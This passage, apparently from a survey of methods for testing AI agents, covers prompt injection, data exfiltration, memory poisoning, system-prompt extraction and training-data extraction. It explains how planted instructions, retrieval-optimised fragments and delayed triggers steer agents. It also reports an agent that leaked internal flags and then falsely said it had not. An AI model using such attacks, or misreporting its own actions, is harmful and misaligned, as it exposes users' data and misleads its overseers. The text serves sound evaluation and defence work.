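The rows in LivePI's results also differ in more than the channel. Each chat surface had one direct message per goal, while email, documents and Gists had ten different framings, and the repository attacks put the harmful behaviour in code. Some of the gap between group chat and email could therefore come from the wording. Each figure rests on single runs, and four repository cases are too few to estimate a rate.

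Separating these influences requires a test that changes only one thing. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, tested 13 models from six providers on two attack surfaces, using the same AgentDojo environments and scoring. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a 14-model study that isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks. For the travel assistant, a tester could move the planted line from the hotel's email to a web page while keeping its wording, the customer's question and the attacker's goal the same.

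Adaptive attacks make it harder to isolate the effect of a single variable, however, because the attacker's wording changes along with the model. Testers can instead hold the attacker's search method and query budget constant and compare how often the attacks succeed on each model or channel. The result then measures the attacker's chance of success rather than the effect of a particular text.

### Who is harmed

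A planted hotel review that steers the travel assistant to a particular hotel might still leave the customer with a good room. The hotels that lost the booking would be worse off, and so would the agency, because outsiders can manipulate its recommendations. A single success rate counts this as one successful attack and doesn't show who was harmed.

Wang and colleagues built StakeBench, which tests agents in a simulated online shop. Its 264 cases cover 12 kinds of harm to users, sellers or the platform. In the indirect injection cases, the attacker controls only what real reviewers and sellers can, namely reviews, ratings and product descriptions. In the remaining cases, which serve as a reference, the attacker alters the user's own message. The team ran each case three times on four agents, each pairing the browsing system NanoBrowser or BrowserUse with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 3,168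 runs in total. Indirect injection succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent, and altering the user's message succeeded more often.

Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one run in five, so a user who checks that the right product has arrived may still miss the attack. Wang and colleagues call it "stealthy parasitism" when an attack succeeds and the task is still completed. This happened in the six pairs in the travel example where the customer got a correct answer and an unwanted suite. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. Wang and colleagues also describe harm to the platform as a near-universal by-product, but this is partly because they assigned at least one platform harm to every indirect attack aimed at a user or seller.

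Attack success depended more on the combination of model and software than on either alone. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised attack success by 27 points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. A GPT-5 judge assigned the labels, and about 91% of its attack-success labels matched those of human annotators.

Planted instructions worked best when they resembled what the user already wanted. When the attacker promoted another product of the kind the user was shopping for, attacks succeeded 71% of the time on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. For a product from a different category, the rates were 31% and 28%. This fits the finding from AgentDojo that conspicuous goals rarely succeed, so a benchmark full of outlandish goals can make an agent look safer than it is. Attacks can also be placed in images. In a small experiment with packs of Diet Pepsi, a false promotional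 claim in one product's picture raised that product's share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%. A low rating beside the picture cut the share to 23%.

### Instructions that wait

In the tests so far, the planted text takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, if it works at all. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Nassi (2026) studied instructions that the agent should follow only once a later condition is met. For example, a line in the hotel's email might apply only once the customer asks about breakfast. On models that almost always ignored a direct instruction, the conditional version led to real tool use in 16.5% of cases on average, against 2.4% for the direct one. On nine production agents, with 30 trials each, the conditional version succeeded 43% to 83% of the time and the direct one at most 3%. A test that ends with the customer's first question would count all of these attacks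 as failures.

Planted text can also outlast the conversation if it is in a document store that the software searches. The software often converts the question and the stored documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and adds the closest matches to the context. An attacker who gets a document into the store still needs the search to select it. *Optimized Indirect Prompt Injection Crosses Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an entry in the testing company Promptfoo's database of attack research, describes an experiment in which the attacker divides a document into one fragment optimised to be found and another that carries the instruction. The evaluation covered 22 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Qwen 3.

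The attack is black-box, but it assumes that a document of the attacker's choosing enters the store. Whether that is realistic depends on the operator. A stranger cannot add a document if only staff can edit the travel agency's handbook. But if the agency automatically files hotel brochures in the same store, anyone who can pose as a hotel can add one, and months later it may affect customers who ask about late arrivals.

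An attacker can also target an assistant's memory, its notes from earlier conversations. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attacker controls only outside content that the assistant reads, and tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. For example, a web page could cause the travel assistant to note that a customer always wants the most expensive room. In a later session, the assistant reads the note from its own records, and the web page is no longer in the context to inspect. The experiments covered models including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. According to Promptfoo's summary, they scored three steps separately: whether the assistant saved the false memory, whether it retrieved that memory in a later session, and whether the memory then changed what it did.

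The separate scores matter because the overall chance is their product:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved)

If the assistant saves the false note 60% of the time, retrieves it in half of the relevant later sessions and acts on it in 40% of those, the attack has a 12% chance of affecting any one relevant session. A tester who puts the note directly into memory would report 20%, and one who puts it directly into the context would report 40%, but the author of a web page has neither kind of access. However, a saved note can be retrieved in any relevant later session, so a customer who returns often may eventually be affected even if the rate per session is low.

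### What a simulation leaves out

*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks. All of its tools are simulated, and they record the agent's requests without carrying them out. This makes the test safe and repeatable, but it measures which tool the agent chooses, not whether the command would succeed. A real network might refuse the command because the agent's account lacks permission. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that an email simulation can record that an agent tried to send a dangerous message, but may leave out whether the account was authorised to send it and whether it arrived. Such tests can overstate the harm an attack would do in practice.

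Simulations can also miss harm. The faulty labels in OpenClaw's group chats came from the software that connects the chat service to the model, so a simulation that passed every planted message to the model as a tool result would not have exposed them.

Operators' instructions and filters are often missing from these tests too. The agents in *Beyond Instruction Override* had no system prompt unless a defence supplied one, which makes the models easier to compare but leaves out part of any real deployment. When a test does include a defence, the results may not apply elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter on incoming text with rules that checked each tool call before it ran, and no attack in LivePI then succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. However, they had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources in their test, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of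 general protection.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Some of the destination addresses in Rashidi's scenarios contained words such as "exfil" and "fake", which few real attackers would choose. A model that refuses to send data to such an address may have resisted the planted instruction, or may only have recognised an obvious trap. It might also comply with an attack because nothing in the scenario looks real enough to harm anyone. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a tester would have to rerun the case with plausible names, addresses and data to see whether the rate changes.

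## Tests of whether an assistant leaks the data in its context

Most leak tests start with a canary, such as the fake booking number LK-20417, which the tester can recognise if it appears somewhere it should not. An unwanted suite shows up in the booking list, but stolen data is only copied, so the tester cannot detect the theft by checking the original.

### Planting a secret and watching the exits

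A tester can put a different made-up booking number in each of four places: a travel assistant's system prompt, its document store, its memory of one customer, and an email in its inbox. The tester then runs an attack and searches everything the assistant sends out for all four numbers. Because each number is in only one place, the tester can tell where a leak began by which number turns up.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built a small test environment on this principle, with a secret that unlocks nothing and tools that only record what the agent tries to send. Each trial consists of one run with a harmless web page and one with planted text. An attack counts as successful only if the agent keeps the secret in the first run and leaks it in the second.

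An assistant can leak data through channels other than its reply to the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes seven channels in systems where several agents work together: the final reply, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and files the agents create. If the travel assistant types a booking number into a web search, the search company receives it even if the customer sees a harmless answer.

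### Exact, partial and paraphrased leaks

Searching for an exact canary string almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses many leaks. On 1,000 labelled passages from agent runs, El Yagoubi and colleagues found 8% of the leaks this way. Adding patterns for formatted data, such as card numbers, raised the share to 18%, and adding a model as judge raised it to 93%. Most of the leaks that only the judge caught were rewordings, such as a mention of diabetes treatment in place of a diagnostic code. The exact search found so few leaks partly because only some of the benchmark's secrets were canaries with a unique string to search for.

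The judge scores how closely a passage matches a secret, and its error rates depend on the score the tester chooses as the threshold for a leak. With a threshold of 0.60, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless passages. With 0.85, it missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose 0.72, which flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. Such errors add up over a long run, as they do with lenient judges of jailbreaks, but an expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks found that 94 were real.

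A long secret, such as a system prompt, can also leak in part. *PSM* (2025) measures this with ROUGE-L recall:

recall = (length of the longest word sequence common to both texts) / (length of the original)

The common words must be in the same order but may have gaps between them. An extraction succeeds if recall exceeds 0.9, and a model judge separately decides whether the reply paraphrases the whole prompt.

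Suppose the travel agency's system prompt has 200 words. A reply that reproduces 170 of them in order, including the booking number, has a recall of 0.85 and doesn't count as a match, while a reply that reproduces 190 in order but omits the number has a recall of 0.95 and does. A tester who wants to know whether the number leaked has to search for it separately.

### Leaks that the final reply does not show

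In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. The agents' final replies contained almost no sensitive data.

The main experiment in *AgentLeak* used pairs of agents in which one delegated work to the other. It covered 4,979 runs on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Data leaked in the final reply in 27.2% of runs and in the messages between agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the reply was clean but data leaked through an internal channel. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, a check of only the replies would miss about 61% of the leaking runs. *AgentLeak* gives the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that figure is a share of all runs.

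These rates depend on a strict definition of a leak. A message between two agents counted if it contained data the task did not require, even if no outsider could read it. A hospital may want to prevent such messages too, but a tester looking for theft should report internal messages separately from requests to outside servers.

### System prompts

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had a coding agent extract the system prompts of other models. The agent chooses among 28 techniques, half of them multi-turn, by computing a score for each:

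UCB(s) = r̄_s + c·√(ln N / n_s)

Here r̄_s is technique s's success rate so far, n_s is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The constant c sets how strongly the agent favours techniques it has rarely tried.

In a controlled test, the researchers compared the extracted prompts with the known originals and scored how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. They tested each model with no defence, with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a detailed description of known extraction techniques.

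| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Description of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered average similarity by only 6%, and the description of techniques lowered it by 18%. It is hard to tell from a score of 0.587 how much of a prompt leaked, because the prompts of two similar assistants would resemble each other even without a leak. A good paraphrase of the travel agency's prompt could score high without containing the booking number, while a reply with only the number would probably score low.

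Zheng and colleagues also tested 41 commercial models, mostly without the original prompts to compare against. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar texts, and by that measure they succeeded on all 41. Where the prompt was known, agreement between attempts correlated closely with accuracy (0.94). But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. Only Grok supplied its prompt word for word. A model reached directly through an API may have no hidden prompt, in which case a consistent answer might only describe how its developer trained it to behave.

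### Retrieved documents

To test whether an assistant leaks data from a document store, testers can check whether a secret in the store reaches a server they control. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a company knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional project. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions. If the agent followed them, it looked up the secret and included it in the address of a web request, which the researchers' server logged.

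The team varied the planted text by rewording, translating or encoding it, and tried each version once, so each success rate is the share of versions that worked. The rates ranged from zero on GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b to 72.4% on Grok 4. They did not rise or fall consistently with the number of parameters. Hermes 4 leaked in 6.0% of cases with 70 billion parameters and 0.1% with 405 billion, while Qwen3 235B, which lies between them in size, leaked in 28.3%.

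If the secret appears in the server log, it has leaked. If the log is empty, the agent may have ignored the instructions, failed to find the secret, or written a faulty address. A tester can tell these apart by also recording the agent's searches of the document store. Rahman and Kim measured leak rates from 0% to 100% on GPT-4o for paraphrases of the same planted request, so a test with one wording is a poor measure of how often an agent leaks data.

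### Stored memories

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) studies an agent that stores past requests and, when a new request arrives, adds the most similar ones to its context. The attacker, an ordinary user, sends prompts that make the agent output these stored requests, and varies the prompts to retrieve different ones. The paper scores the attack by the number of distinct requests recovered, which is more useful than a yes-or-no score because an attacker may want as many records as possible.

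Suppose the travel assistant has 500 stored requests and retrieves four at a time. An attacker who sends 30 prompts, all of them successful, gets 120 records, but if many are repeats, only 70 may be distinct. The attack would then have a 100% success rate but recover only 14% of the stored requests.

Many services keep a separate memory for each user, which should stop one customer from reading another's records. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack that works despite this separation. The attacker develops a tool that the agent uses. The tool's output causes the agent to look up the current user's memories and pass them to the attacker in later tool calls. The attack can continue until the user's session ends.

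The agent reads only the memories of the customer it is serving, so the separation between customers works as intended, but that customer's data still gets out through the agent's tool calls. A tester who logs in as one customer and looks only for another customer's canary would miss this leak. The tester also needs to plant a canary in the logged-in customer's own memory and search the arguments of every tool call for it.

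### Personal data that an agent sees while working

An agent also picks up data during ordinary tasks. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers could extract this data in AgentDojo's simulated bank. AgentDojo's existing leak tests covered only data from tools the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. The new attacks instructed the agent to email an outsider any data it had seen during its task.

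The first experiment combined 16 banking tasks with four planted requests. One asked for the customer's account balance and address, one for the password alone, and two for the password with one or both of the other items. The six models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 17B.

Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on most models and 40% on Llama 4. Most models also completed 15% to 50% fewer of the users' tasks when under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better under attack, but this may be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

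Success rates varied widely with the kind of data requested. The request for balance and address succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4. The request for the password alone failed every time on every model except Llama 4. Asking for the password together with something else raised the success rate, but mostly because any one leaked item counted as a success. When Alizadeh and colleagues counted only passwords in the request for two items, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked them in 18.75% of cases, Llama 4 did in 12.5%, and the other models never did. When the request covered three items, some models that had not leaked the password before did so.

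A wider test with items such as passport and card numbers showed a similar pattern. Its scoring code counts a value as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or in the log of a tool call. The customer reads the output, so some of these leaks may have reached only the data's owner.

The researchers then added 32 tasks, for a total of 48, and tested GPT-4o with several defences. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average across task types. They succeeded most often on tasks that look up account details or change login settings, and less often on payments. A planted request to fetch and send data may stand out less when the user has also asked the agent to fetch data. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when not under attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

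| Defence | Tasks completed, 16 tasks | Attack success, 16 tasks | Tasks completed, 48 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 7.8 | 81.2 | 11.4 |
| Markers around tool results | 78.8 | 7.0 | 73.1 | 10.3 |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.0 | 0 | 79.1 | 7.3 |
| Classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection | 43.8 | 0 | 47.9 | 1.5 |
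| Only the tools the task needs | 50.0 | 3.1 | 83.3 | 1.0 |

With the user's request repeated, the agent leaked nothing on the first 16 tasks, but it completed only four of them. On the full set of 48, it completed about 38 and did leak data, so the earlier zero may only reflect how few tasks it completed. The agent probably did better on some of the original tasks the second time, because even if it completed all 32 new ones, it must also have completed about six of the original 16.

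### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant may disclose too much even when nobody is trying to steal anything. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test of this by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore. Each institute designed six routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or writing a public help page from internal records. In one task, an assistant sends meeting notes to everyone who attended, including people from another company. The notes mention that the assistant's company might sue them.

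Both institutes ran all 12 tasks ten times on each of three unnamed agents, in test environments they had built independently. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs. For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about doing the job correctly and some about handling data safely. The judge checked the contents of the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. The table gives the percentage of runs that met every criterion, with Singapore's environment before the slash and Korea's after.

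| Tasks | Agent | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 38.3 / 41.7 | 51.7 / 56.7 | 16.7 / 15.0 |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3 / 35.0 | 100 / 98.3 | 58.3 / 35.0 |
| Singapore's | C | 50.0 / 43.3 | 55.0 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 26.7 |
| Korea's | A | 71.4 / 70.0 | 46.4 / 40.0 | 21.4 / 20.0 |
| Korea's | B | 74.5 / 66.7 | 60.0 / 52.9 | 36.4 / 31.7 |
| Korea's | C | 65.4 / 50.0 | 36.5 / 38.0 | 19.2 / 18.3 |

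The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria. But an agent that meets each of ten criteria 93% of the time, independently, will meet all ten in fewer than half its runs.

An agent could complete a task correctly and still behave unsafely. In Singapore's environment, agents A and C met every correctness criterion in a task about a late delivery, but neither had a single fully safe run. The simulated customer in that task was pushy and asked for supplier details that the agent was not allowed to share, so the task was close to an attack.

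An agent can also look safe because it never got far enough to leak data. If an agent sends no email, the judge marks the criteria about the email's content as "not applicable" and leaves them out of the safety score. Baek and colleagues report that this was most common for agent C on Korea's tasks in Korea's environment, where 19.1% of safety criteria were marked "not applicable".

The agents' own accounts of their runs were unreliable. In one refund case, an agent told the customer about internal risk flags and then reported that it had not. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 95.6% of criteria in one environment and 99.3% in the other.

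A test with an attacker also needs a baseline without one, so that the tester can subtract the leaks that would have happened anyway. Otherwise, the attack success rate can be misleading. *AgentLeak* reports a 79.9% success rate for its attacks, counting a leak through any channel. But messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. Attacks therefore seem to have added little to the leaks in those messages.

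In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent built on a small Qwen model contacted the attacker's server in 88% of runs when the planted text was on the page itself, and in none of the 120 baseline runs with harmless pages. The attack clearly caused those requests. But an agent reading a harmless page would have little reason to contact the attacker's address, so the baseline result doesn't show that the agent handles data carefully in other ways.

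A baseline also has to come from the same test environment as the attack. Agent B was correct and safe in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's tasks in one environment and 35.0% in the other, although the institutes had tried to align their tests. A gap of that size could hide the effect of an attack or be mistaken for such an effect.

### What the model may see and what it may send

A leak test can also measure where a defence acts. In AgentSecBench, Alpay and Alpay describe an operator's policy as two filters. The first limits what the model may see, for example by removing other customers' records, and the second limits what it may do or send, for example by allowing only certain tools. The benchmark separately records whether the forbidden item was still visible when the model began to write and whether the model used it.

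The experiments used two very small Qwen3 models and eight cases per kind of attack, so each figure below is based on 16 runs. In one kind of attack, the context contained another customer's secret. In the other, a tool result contained a request for the agent to use a forbidden tool.

| Defence | Secret leaked | Forbidden tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
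| Removing other customers' secrets | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Removing mentions of forbidden tools | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| All defences combined | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Markers left the secret visible, and it leaked more often than with no defence at all, though with so few runs some of the increase may be chance. Each kind of removal stopped the problem it was designed for and did nothing for the other. In these experiments, however, even the tool restriction worked by changing what the model read. Alpay and Alpay treat a check that blocks a forbidden action after the model has chosen it only in theory:

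P(forbidden action) ≤ r × (q·p + (1 − q)·δ)

Here q is the share of cases in which removal fails and the forbidden item stays visible, and p is the chance that the model then uses it. The chance that the model produces the item without having seen it is δ, and r is the largest share of forbidden actions that the final check misses. Suppose q is 10%, p is 50%, δ is zero and r is 20%. Removal alone would limit the risk to 5%, the check alone to 10%, and both together to 1%.

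The travel assistant needs some sensitive data to do its job. It can't ask the hotel about a late arrival without the customer's real booking number, so the operator has to leave the number in the context and control where the assistant sends it. Canary tests usually avoid this difficulty. Rahman and Kim chose a secret with no legitimate use in the task, so that any request to an outsider that contained it was a leak. A real booking number should reach the hotel and nobody else, so a test has to check each message's recipient as well as its content.

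## Extraction of training data when the training set is known

Suppose the travel agency fine-tunes a model on several years of customers' emails so that the assistant picks up the agency's style. The model's weights may then contain booking numbers from those emails. A tester needs a copy of the emails to compare with every output. Otherwise, the tester can't tell real booking numbers from invented ones or count the emails and booking numbers that an attack failed to recover.

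Researchers usually know what is in a model's training data either because its developers published the data, as they did for the Pythia and OLMo families, or because the researchers added text of their own before training started.

### Planted canaries and exposure

Training can make a secret more likely without making the model print it, so searching the output for a canary isn't enough. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a finer measure called exposure. The tester picks a canary at random from a set R of possible secrets, adds it to the training data and trains the model. The tester then sorts all the possible secrets by how likely the model considers them, and the canary's position in that list is its rank:

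exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Suppose the tester adds the line "The code for the key safe is 481903" to the agency's emails. There are a million six-digit codes, so if the model ranks the planted code first, the exposure is log₂ of a million, or about 19.9 bits, which is the maximum. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and an attacker who tried the codes in the model's order would need 1,000 guesses.

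*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) points out that a canary the model has not memorized lands in the middle of the list on average, where its exposure is about 1. An unmemorized canary reaches an exposure of 10 by chance about once in a thousand cases, so one such result among hundreds of canaries is weak evidence of memorization.

Even a canary with maximum exposure may not appear in ordinary use. In one of the 2018 experiments, the model assigned a planted nine-digit number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up. But the planted number began with 2, and the most likely first digit after the opening words was 0, so a user who let the model complete the sentence with the most likely digit at each step would not have found it.

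Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion model, which Google had trained on billions of word sequences from users' mail. The model did not measurably memorize canaries that they inserted only a few times. After 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10, still far too low for their extraction methods to work. A much smaller translation model, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, fully memorized a canary after four insertions. Memorization began early in training, well before the models started to overfit, and standard remedies for overfitting did not prevent it. Only training with differential privacy, explained below, eliminated memorization completely, but it made the models somewhat less accurate.

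The choice of canary affects the result. Random strings are distinctive, but methods that adjust only a small part of a model may fail to learn them, and they don't resemble anything a customer would write. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual but mostly coherent canaries at a high randomness setting. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails, a public archive of company mail, with 3,000 canaries inserted and another 3,000 held out. They then tested whether the model could complete the last ten tokens of each canary from the first 50. Subtracting the number of held-out canaries completed from the number of inserted ones completed corrects for guesses based on ordinary language. The new canaries gave stronger signals than earlier designs, and testers can inspect or repeat them without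 exposing anyone's real mail.

### Extraction from a prefix

To test whether a model can reproduce a passage known to be in its training set, researchers usually give it the first part, often 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Most published extraction rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each passage gets a single yes or no.

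Chat products usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability q that one sample reproduces the whole continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The chance that the text appears at least once in n samples is then

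P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

When q = 0.001, it takes 693 samples to have an even chance of extracting the passage at least once, and 2,302 to have a 90% chance. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is true here because every sample starts from the same prompt. It was only an illustration for jailbreaks, where attackers learn from their failures. The tester can calculate q without drawing any samples, because one pass through the model gives all the token probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, by multiplying the probabilities at the steps where the tokens appear.

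Greedy decoding can miss text that the model is quite likely to produce. In one example from Pythia 12B, greedy decoding produced 36 correct tokens in a row. The next correct token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding produced a different one and never returned to the correct text. With random sampling, the model produced the entire passage in 16.2% of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With enough samples, the rates reached 9.04% and 16.07%. The two methods could also rank models differently. For example, greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of samples.

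However, the greedy rate can overstate how much someone with few attempts could extract. If an email counts as extracted only when the chance of recovering it is at least 50%, matching Pythia 2.8B's greedy rate takes more than 17 samples per email.

A model sampled hundreds of thousands of times might also produce a passage by coincidence. To test this, Hayes and colleagues used emails that the model had not seen. After 500,000 samples, 0.3% of these met a 90% threshold, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a collection built for spam research, so they may have been harder to predict for other reasons, but the gap is too wide for coincidence to explain most of the extractions.

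### Books in open-weight models

An average extraction rate can hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic method to Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that figures in several copyright lawsuits. They tested 17 models and examined 50 books in detail. For each book, they moved a window of 100 tokens forward ten characters at a time and calculated q for the second half of every window. The table shows the percentage of each of two novels that they could extract at different minimum probabilities per attempt.

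| Model | Book | q ≥ 75% | q ≥ 50% | q ≥ 10% | q ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 16.75 | 43.26 | 75.44 | 90.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1.69 | 4.40 | 15.00 | 25.48 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
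| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Even a 1% chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is high, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B produces the next 50 tokens in at least half of its attempts.

As with *Sandman Slim*, the models had memorized little of most of the 50 books. The exceptions included *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized almost entirely. Cooper and colleagues had expected models to memorize more of popular books, since other websites repeat their text. Memorization also varied within a book. Llama 1 65B had memorized long stretches of *Harry Potter* but could not reproduce the passages between them. Model size alone didn't determine how much a model memorized, since DeepSeek V1 67B had memorized much less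 of *Harry Potter* than Llama models of similar size.

A failure to extract a book is informative only if the book is known to have been in the training set. Pythia's training data contained Books3, which includes *Harry Potter*, but the model memorized almost none of the book. Meta has documented its use of Books3 for the first Llama models, but the contents of many other training sets are undisclosed. For those models, a successful extraction still shows memorization, because long exact matches are too unlikely to occur by chance, but a failure could mean either that the model did not retain the book or that it was never trained on it.

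The window test also assumes that the attacker has 50 tokens of the book for each extraction. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* from its first line with Llama 3.1 70B. Their program fed the model's own output back to it, 50 tokens at a time, and compared several possible continuations at each step. On the ninth attempt it produced nearly the whole book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the original. The program helped by inserting the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The agency's emails are much less widely copied than *Harry Potter*, so this result can't show how much of them a model would memorize.

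### Text that a model almost reproduces

If a test counts only exact matches from greedy decoding, a passage with one wrong token counts the same as a passage the model has never seen. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), instead count the tokens in a continuation that are not the model's first choice when it is given the correct text up to that point. A continuation of n tokens with k such misses is a "k/n-correction". Among ten-token continuations of 7,000 passages from Pythia 6.9B's training data, 10.5% had no misses, 8.2% had one and 10.6% had two.

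The description of the remaining 89.5% as partly memorized probably goes too far. Four to six misses were most common, and a model can guess several tokens out of ten from grammar and context without having seen the passage. Separating memorization from good guessing would require a comparison with similar unseen text. Passages with one or two misses are more likely to involve memorization, although some may simply be predictable.

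To recover such passages, Chen and Shokri use a smaller reference model, which has presumably memorized less. At each step, their method, called membership decoding, takes the target's 20 likeliest tokens and chooses the one with the highest score:

score(v) = 2·P_target(v) / (1.5·P_reference(v) + 0.5)

Suppose one of the agency's emails says "please call the manager", and the model has to continue "please call the". The model gives "office" a probability of 45% and "manager" 40%, so greedy decoding wrongly picks "office". The reference model gives "office" 30% and "manager" 5%. Membership decoding scores "office" 0.95 and "manager" 1.39, and it picks "manager" because training seems to have raised that word's probability more.

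On Pythia 6.9B, membership decoding recovered 9.1% of the passages with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. Greedy decoding can recover none of these. But membership decoding recovered only 87.1% of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, because it introduced errors into the rest. The losses roughly cancel the gains, so the two methods recover similar totals but somewhat different passages. Running both would raise the total by about one percentage point. The larger gap in the Enron experiments, between 1.3% and 9.04%, is stronger evidence of how much greedy tests fail to find.

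Membership decoding needs the probabilities of the leading tokens, which some commercial APIs provide. Returning fewer of them makes the attack harder.

### Membership inference as a game

An attacker who can't extract a text may still learn that it was in the training set, which can be sensitive in itself. If the agency had trained a model only on complaints, membership would reveal who had complained.

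To test membership inference, the tester flips a coin for each text to decide whether it goes into the training set, then trains the model. The attacker scores each text using the model's response to it and labels those above a threshold as members of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Many studies summarise the results across all thresholds as the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

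An attacker who wants to accuse or expose someone needs a low false-positive rate, because most candidates are usually not members. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 residents have complained to the agency. An attack that identifies 50% of them with a false-positive rate of 5% flags 50 complainers and 495 other people, so about 9% of the people it flags had complained. An attack that identifies only 5% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags five complainers and about one other person. The second attack is more dangerous to the people it flags, although it would look weaker if judged only by the number of members found.

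The simplest attacks use the model's loss, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. Common phrases also have a low loss, so an attack has to correct for how predictable the text was anyway. One method from 2021, called Zlib, compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. A stronger attack, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and calculates

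Λ = P(observed loss | text in training) / P(observed loss | text not in training)

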